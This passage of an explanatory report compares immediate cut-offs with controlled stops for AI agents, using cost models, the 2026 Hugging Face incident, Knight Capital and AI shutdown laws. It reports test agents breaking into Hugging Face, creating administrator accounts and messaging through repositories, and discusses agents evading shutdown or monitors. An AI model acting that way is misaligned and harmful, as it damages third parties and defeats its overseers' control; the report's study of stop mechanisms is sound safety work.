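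This is a vendor's view, and ETN gives no figures for how common either problem is. Even if emergencies are rare, they can cost more than controlled stops save in routine cases. Suppose a controlled stop saves $600 of repairs in each of 99 routine cases, or $59,400 in total. If an attacker in the hundredth case does $1,000 of damage a second throughout a 60-second grace period, that case costs $60,000. A company that always uses the stop that suits the most common case could therefore lose all that it had saved.

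Cutting an agent off can also do more damage than letting it finish. Suppose an agent is replacing a shop's price list, and an operator notices it has misspelled one product's name. If the operator cuts it off after it has removed the old prices but before it has added the new ones, the shop can't sell anything. Shutting down a model can also disrupt critical services that depend on it, as IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out.

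Crash-safe design weakens this argument. If the agent had replaced the price list in a single transaction, the shop would have kept its old prices.

Operators may also hesitate to use a stop if they expect it to leave hours of repairs. Check Point similarly warns that users will try to get around security software that interrupts their work too readily. Such hesitation seems plausible, but ETN reports no measurements of it.

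### A simple break-even model

This model uses invented numbers to illustrate the choice. Suppose harmful writes cost h dollars per second and a controlled stop takes T seconds. A cut-off causes partial writes and other problems that cost R dollars to repair. Assume for now that the cut-off works instantly, that a controlled stop always succeeds, and that the harmful writes continue at the same rate until the stop is complete.

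The harm done before the stop is the same either way. After that, the controlled stop costs hT and the cut-off costs R, so the controlled stop is cheaper while

hT < R, or T < R / h

If an agent makes 5 bad writes a second at $2 each, h is $10 a second. With R, the cost of a cut-off, at $600, the break-even point is 60 seconds, and a 20-second controlled stop would cost $200. If each bad write costs $100 instead, h is $500 a second, the break-even point falls to 1.2 seconds, and the same 20-second stop would cost $10,000.

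### Making the model more realistic

A cut-off that takes d seconds to work costs hd + R, which moves the break-even point to R/h + d. With a 10-second delay, the break-even point for the agent making $100 mistakes rises from 1.2 seconds to 11.2. If the operator can cut the agent off only by revoking an access token that remains valid for an hour afterwards, a one-minute controlled stop is faster.

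The controlled stop may also fail. Say this happens with probability p, and the operator then cuts the agent off after T seconds. The controlled stop is cheaper on average while

T < (1 − p)(R/h + d)

If half of all controlled stops fail, the 11.2 seconds become 5.6.

A few irreversible writes can account for most of the cost. The agent in the earlier example makes 5 bad writes a second at $2 each, or $10 per second. If one write in 1,000 also causes a further $20,000 of permanent damage, for example by sending a confidential file to a customer, this adds an average of $20 per write, or $100 per second. The harm rises to $110 per second, and the break-even point falls from 60 seconds to about 5.5. A cut-off can also cause permanent damage, such as a payment whose outcome nobody can ever establish, so R should include that cost.

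The operator usually doesn't know h. In a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software, nine in ten IT leaders said they could find rogue agents, but only 26% thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes (IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*).

The calculation should use the average value of h, not the most likely one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the bad writes cost $10 a second and a 10% chance that they cost $500 a second. The average is $59 a second, which gives a break-even point of about 10 seconds. The most likely value, $10 a second, would give 60 seconds.

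Investigating first is also expensive. At an average of $59 a second, three minutes of investigation would cost about $10,600, compared with the $600 for repairs after a cut-off. The operator should therefore stop the writes before investigating.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The stops came in stages, and several were unrelated to one another. The table combines information from OpenAI's technical report and a review led by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

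| Date (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | After an alert about earlier test runs, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop them |
| 5 July | OpenAI took an affected internal service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stopped at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out of its systems |
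| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised a new alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff began stopping the active test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocked all new runs of the test |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved |
| 29 July | OpenAI shut down one more version from the same model family |

The biggest single stop, on 12 July, may have been an accident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, say they don't know the cause but think an outside process probably killed the agents, since so many stopped at once. They didn't check the ends of the agents' records to confirm this.

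OpenAI does not say whether its staff killed the runs on 19 July or let them wind down. METR's review did not cover OpenAI's response. The incident therefore can't show which kind of stop works better, but it does show the harm in starting either one late.

OpenAI made its first stops 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or 2.7 a minute. At that rate, the agents would have taken about 900 actions between the alert and the first stops, and about 3 more during a one-minute grace period. The activity on 19 July was in OpenAI's own systems and may have been faster or slower, but the delay mattered far more than the choice between an immediate cut-off and a controlled stop.

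An agent created an administrator account at 16:48 that day, nearly five hours after the alert. OpenAI's staff deleted it at 00:55 the next morning. In the first hours of 20 July, they also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made, shut down six pods and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. They then had to rebuild a cluster of machines, a database and storage systems.

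Stopping the agents ended their activity but did not repair the damage at Hugging Face. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company separately removed the intruder's remaining access, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Under the company's new rule for serious alerts, teams should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also developing software to end a test if nobody responds. The new rule rightly makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. But 30 minutes is a long time for an agent that can write several times a second, so such an agent also needs an automatic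 block on its writes.

### Knight Capital's 2012 loss

Share trading has had a similar problem. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital began using new software, but one of its eight servers still had old code, which sent out unintended orders. Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm.

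That averages about $170,000 a second. Even if an immediate cut-off had caused $10 million of extra damage, it would have saved more than that within a minute.

Knight's staff tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers send unintended orders as well. An operator who tries to correct an agent while it is still writing runs the same risk.

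Stock exchanges could already halt trading in a share whose price moved sharply, but Knight's orders triggered halts in only a few of the 154 stocks involved. In the years after the loss, US exchanges introduced kill switches that can block a single firm's orders. These switches stop orders at the receiving end, much as fencing stops an agent's writes.

Neither a trading halt nor a kill switch reverses completed trades. Knight was left with billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions. Blocking new orders is still fairly safe, because each trade either happens or doesn't. The exception is when a firm has bought one stock and is about to sell another to balance the risk. A block between the two trades leaves the firm exposed, much as a cut-off can leave an agent's change half finished.

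### Mixed responses

An operator doesn't have to choose between ending everything and letting everything finish.

| Response | What ends at once | What continues | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block new writes and let the current transaction end | New writes | One open transaction | The open transaction may be the harmful one |
| Make the agent read-only | All new writes, including later steps of the same transaction | Reading data | The agent may still leak what it reads |
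| Cut off one tool | Actions through that tool | All other work | The agent may try another route |
| Start a controlled stop with a short deadline | New tool calls | Current writes, until the deadline | A slow write may still end half done |

Blocking new writes can make a controlled stop worthwhile even when each mistake is expensive. Under the simple model, a controlled stop was worthwhile for the agent whose bad writes cost $100 each only if it took no more than 1.2 seconds. But if the operator immediately blocks new writes while three are under way, letting those three finish costs at most $300, no matter how long they take. That is half the cost of repairing a cut-off, and rolling them back may be cheaper.

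Switching the agent to read-only access suits an operator who wants to investigate without losing the agent's context. It can still cause a partial write if the agent was between two steps of a change. It is also a poor response to suspected data theft, because theft may need only read access and a way to send the data out.

Cutting off one tool works well when the fault is in the tool. If an agent's email tool is sending every message twice, the operator can block that tool and let the agent carry on with its database work. This could backfire with an over-eager agent, because a missing tool is the sort of obstacle that leads such an agent to try something it shouldn't.

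Several companies sell graded controls of this kind. Straiker's product can suspend one agent, revoke its access to particular tools or data, or take it offline, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*. These are the vendors' descriptions, not test results.

Check Point instead compares each action the agent plans with its original task. Its software allows safe actions, blocks dangerous ones and offers the agent a safer way to continue. In the company's own experiments, offering a safer alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished almost as many tasks as they did without protection. ETN notes that these were research experiments, not tests of a commercial product. The method depends on the software recognising a dangerous action before it happens.

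### Five cases

The table applies the fuller formula, with R at $600 and a cut-off that takes 2 seconds to work. The harm rates and failure chances are again invented. The last column gives the longest controlled stop that would be cheaper than a cut-off.

| Case | Harm per second | Chance that a controlled stop fails | Longest worthwhile controlled stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned maintenance | $0 | 2% | No limit |
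| Runaway loop | $1 | 10% | About 9 minutes |
| Mistaken but honest agent | $10 | 10% | 56 seconds |
| Agent whose aims are in doubt | $59 on average | 50% | 6 seconds |
| Hijacked agent | $500 | 90% | 0.3 seconds |

Planned maintenance is the easiest case, because the agent is doing nothing wrong. The harness can wait for the end of the task, or for the next safe point if the task might take hours. The maintenance schedule sets the deadline. A cut-off makes sense only if the team has arranged the work so that killing the agent does almost no harm.

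An agent in a runaway loop repeats the same work. ServiceNow, which makes software for business processes, automatically disables an agent if something keeps triggering it on the same records (ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026)). The main harm there is the cost of unnecessary use, so a few more seconds matter little. The harness should still stop the agent before the next tool call instead of waiting for the end of the task, because the loop may never end. If every round of the loop sends a payment, the harm rate is much higher than in the table, and the operator should block the payments immediately.

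A controlled stop is usually right when an honest agent has misunderstood its task and the harness still works properly. The harness should roll back the current transaction rather than finish it. For example, if an agent was asked to archive customers who have bought nothing for two years but is archiving everyone who joined two years ago, finishing the transaction would archive more of the wrong customers.

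Such mistakes can be hard to notice. An agent that pays a supplier twice does so with a valid login, so it looks to security software like an authorised user doing an authorised task, as PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* explains. If the agent has been making the same mistake at the same rate for an hour, letting it run for another 30 seconds adds less than 1% to the damage.

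An immediate cut-off is right when an agent has been hijacked, and waiting for a person to approve it may take too long. Few companies have automated this step. In a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals that PYMNTS cites, 11% said they automatically block an agent that goes beyond its job. Another 38% wait for a person to approve the action, and 24% only record it.

An automatic cut-off will sometimes stop an agent that is working properly. With the table's numbers, each false alarm costs about $600 in repairs, while waiting ten minutes for a person to act during a real attack costs $300,000. The automatic cut-off is therefore worthwhile if more than about one alarm in 500 is real. Its protection is lost, however, if false alarms are so frequent that staff disable it.

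The hardest case is an agent that has done things nobody asked for, when the operator can't tell whether it made a mistake or is pursuing a goal of its own. Check Point's distinction doesn't help much here. ETN gives the Hugging Face incident as an example of over-eagerness, yet those agents were doing serious harm and someone had to stop them. The operator should therefore base the decision on how much harm the agent could do and how far the harness can still be trusted.

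When the agent's aims are in doubt, the stop should not depend on the model. The operator can first block writes at the store, then cut the model off without warning or another turn. Software that the agent can't change can roll back open transactions within a short deadline. The operator should also keep the agent's logs and files for the investigation, as OpenAI did when it preserved the storage of the service it took offline on 5 July.

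Even this may not be enough for a very capable system. Researchers don't yet know whether people could stop an AI system designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The most powerful systems also run on many computers, so switching off one server may not stop them. A partial safeguard is to give every agent short-lived credentials, as a security specialist recommended to IT Brew. If the agent can't renew them itself, they stop working even if nobody can find every copy of the agent.

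## What do laws and official guidance ask of a stop?

Lawmakers and security agencies increasingly want AI systems to have an off switch, but few of their texts cover a write that is already under way. The EU's AI Act comes closest, requiring certain systems to be able to halt "in a safe state". Most texts leave the choice between a cut-off and a controlled stop to the company that supplies or runs the system. An older EU rule on computerised share trading is more specific about unfinished work.

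### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's stop rule applies only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that merges customer accounts or edits code would normally be in neither group, so the stop rule wouldn't apply to it.

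Paragraph 4(e) of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official consolidated text, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button, or something similar, that "allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state". The company that supplies the system (the provider) has this duty. It can build the stop in or specify measures for the organisation that uses the system (the deployer). The measures must be proportionate to the risks and to how independently the system acts.

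Article 14 sets no time limit for the stop and does not define "safe state". The phrase seems better read as covering the data as well as the AI system. Human oversight under the article is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and half-finished data can cause such harm. For example, if a bank's agent is applying new lending rules to 1,000 applications and someone cuts it off after 600, the bank is treating two groups of applicants differently. On a narrower reading, the phrase describes only the AI system, so switching the agent off would be enough to comply, whatever condition its database was in. The rule doesn't apply yet, so no court has had to decide which reading is right.

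Even on the broader reading, many partial writes would not count. For example, a stock list missing 20 chairs inconveniences the warehouse but doesn't threaten anyone's health or rights.

The provider and deployer can choose the kind of stop. If the bank's agent prepares all its decisions in a private copy and publishes them in one transaction, a cut-off leaves the records in a safe state. If it changes live records one at a time, the bank probably needs a controlled stop or a quick way to restore the old decisions. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the system's output, but it doesn't specify how.

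### Start dates after the 2026 Omnibus

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14. They now apply from:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I

The delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish technical standards, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. Regulators will presume that a provider who follows the standards complies with the Act. If the standards define a safe state, that definition could matter more in practice than the wording of Article 14.

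A system that is already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Switching an agent to a newer language model could end its exemption, if that counts as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery rules, reflecting those in the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. A factory robot with high-risk AI would then be subject to both the AI Act's version of a stop and the traditional emergency stop in the same body of law. The emergency stop rule is more precise because it covers speed as well as safety.

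### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. They cite the attack on Hugging Face as one of their reasons.

The draft text of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated 13 July, would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

- It offers other people access to an AI system, for example as a hosted service.
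- Developing that system took computing power worth more than $100 million.
- The company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. As drafted, they cover the largest AI developers and perhaps a few big software companies that build on their models, but not a shop or bank that only uses an agent.

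According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require these companies to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. The draft is less strict about throttling, which the Secretary would only have to consider requiring. The last column below gives the likely effect on a customer's agent in the middle of a write.

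| Measure | Status in the draft | Likely effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle: slow the model, or limit access or computing power | To be considered | It continues more slowly, and any open transaction may hold its locks for longer |
| Suspend a risky account, user or pattern of use | Required | It gets no new replies if it belongs to that account |
| Suspend the whole system | To be considered | It gets no new replies for the time being |
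| Stop the model from generating replies | Required | It gets no new replies |
| Shut down the system | Required | It gets no new replies |
| Switch to a backup system or an earlier version | To be considered | A different model continues the task |

The draft does not explain how suspending a system differs from stopping its replies or shutting it down, but the difference is small for the agent's data because all three act on the model. Tool calls already requested can still run, and the customer's harness can still clean up. All three would also cut off every customer at once, including those whose agents were working normally.

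The government could order a stop only after a "covered incident". An incident counts if, for example, an AI system interferes with a lawful shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, also counts.

Incidents during structured testing don't count, which is odd because the Hugging Face attack began in a test. The draft defines red-teaming, one form of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exception ended when the agents broke out. The sponsors would do better to settle this in the text.

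### Speed and unfinished writes in the bill

The bill gives no deadline for the shutdown itself. The Secretary could order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would then have to do three things "as soon as practicable":

- preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its telemetry (records of its operation)
- notify users and operators, as far as practicable, of the order and how it might affect them
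- confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Violating the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. The Secretary would also have to verify the shutdown through an audit, an inspection or technical records, which is sensible because agent software often reports a stop that hasn't happened.

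The bill doesn't mention unfinished writes. It requires the Secretary to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and the switch to a backup system is meant for operations that depend on the model. But a backup model that takes over a half-finished task could repeat a payment, as any replacement agent could. The preserved telemetry might show which tool calls the model requested, but not whether the last ones took effect in a customer's database.

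A notice would help users most if it came before the shutdown. Even a minute's warning could let many harnesses reach a safe point. But it would also give a dangerous system another minute to act, so a fixed warning period would be a mistake. The Secretary could allow a warning when the incident is not urgent. The draft permits this but doesn't require it.

### The Senate's AI Emergency Button Act

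Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a separate bill requiring any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch. The companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate for unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The objection blocked the request, but the Senate did not vote the bill down.

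Paul argued that a broad requirement could affect AI throughout the economy and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a further delay.

Paul was concerned about how many systems the bill would cover, but prescriptions are also a good example of why an off switch alone is not enough. If an agent is replacing one drug with another in a patient's record, cutting it off between the two steps could leave the patient with neither drug.

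### The joint guidance of May 2026

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The guidance is not legally binding, and it covers agents based on language models at companies of any size. For now, the agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

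The guidance recommends that people be able to interrupt an agent during a task and reverse its actions afterwards. It doesn't set a time limit or state whether the interruption should wait for writes in progress to finish. A company could therefore follow it with either an immediate cut-off or a controlled stop, but would need some way to undo the agent's work.

By default, agents should "stop and escalate issues to human reviewers in uncertain scenarios", which the agencies call fail-safe. The name fits an agent that is unsure before it starts a change better than one that becomes unsure halfway through moving the 20 chairs between stock lists. Like the two-legged robot, an agent that stops partway can still cause harm. The harness should undo the first step or finish the second under supervision before it hands the case to a person.

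The guidance also recommends rollback, but in one passage rollback means returning to "known-good agent behaviours", for instance by reinstalling an earlier version of the agent. This prevents the same mistake in future but does not restore records the agent has already changed.

Several of the other recommendations would make a stop easier:

- Assess each type of action by its likely impact and how easily someone can reverse it.
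- Require a person's approval for costly mistakes, such as deleting critical records.
- Automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.
- Keep agents from writing to the logs, so that the records stay reliable for a later repair.

To disrupt malicious activity, the agencies suggest limits that interrupt long-running tasks. These limits could cause partial writes, because long tasks are often bulk changes to shared data. The interruption should therefore come at a safe point unless there are signs of an attack.

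The agencies conclude that organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. This advice supports arranging the work so that the agent can be stopped safely, even if it then runs more slowly.

### The British advice of August 2026

On 20 August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, published further advice after several incidents in which AI models acted without authorisation. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

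The NCSC wants organisations to keep an emergency shutdown that can rapidly "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. It is clearly asking organisations to have an immediate cut-off available, such as blocking the agent's network access, but they can still use a controlled stop for maintenance or a minor mistake.

The NCSC also recommends sandboxes and tightly managed access. These limit what the agent can damage before anyone stops it, but they don't repair a half-finished change where the agent is allowed to write.

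### The EU rule on trading algorithms

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets rules for investment firms that trade by algorithm. Article 12 requires these firms to be able, as an emergency measure, to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they are connected to. The regulation calls this "kill functionality".

An order to buy shares is a write to the exchange's records. The firm can normally withdraw the order until the exchange finds a seller, and the trade is the commit point. If a firm has ordered 1,000 shares and bought 400 when it uses the kill function, the exchange cancels the order for the other 600. The firm keeps the 400 and has to decide separately whether to sell them.

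Unlike the AI texts, this rule specifies which unfinished work the firm must be able to cancel and how quickly. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, much as fencing needs a run number on each write. However, Article 12 covers only orders already sent, so the firm also has to stop the algorithm, which may otherwise send new ones.

Lawmakers couldn't simply copy the rule for agents, because it depends on exchanges that accept cancellations, and many of the services that agents use don't. A comparable rule could require an operator to be able to cancel every queued action and roll back every open transaction at once, and then list the writes whose outcome is still unknown.

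### Meeting several rules at once

The table compares the texts on what must be stoppable, how fast, and in what condition.

| Text | What must be stoppable | How fast | Condition afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | No time limit | A "safe state", not defined |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The largest developers' AI systems | No deadline for the stop itself | Weights and telemetry preserved; nothing on unfinished writes |
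| Joint guidance (advice) | Agents, during a task | No time limit | Actions can be reversed |
| NCSC (interim advice) | Agents that behave unexpectedly | Rapidly | Damage limited in advance by sandboxes and restricted access |
| EU trading rule | Unexecuted orders | Immediately | Waiting orders cancelled; completed trades stand |

A company that runs a high-risk agent in both the EU and the UK might have to satisfy Article 14 and also want to follow the NCSC's advice. A slow controlled stop could leave a safe state but would not be rapid, while a bare cut-off would be rapid but could leave an unsafe state. The simplest way to achieve both is again to have the agent work on a private copy, which is published in one final transaction.

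If the agent also sends payments or emails, the company needs more than a private copy. It needs to pause the outgoing queue immediately and have a clean-up identity for checking requests already sent. It should also keep the results of its stop tests, because they are better evidence of a safe stop than having a stop button.
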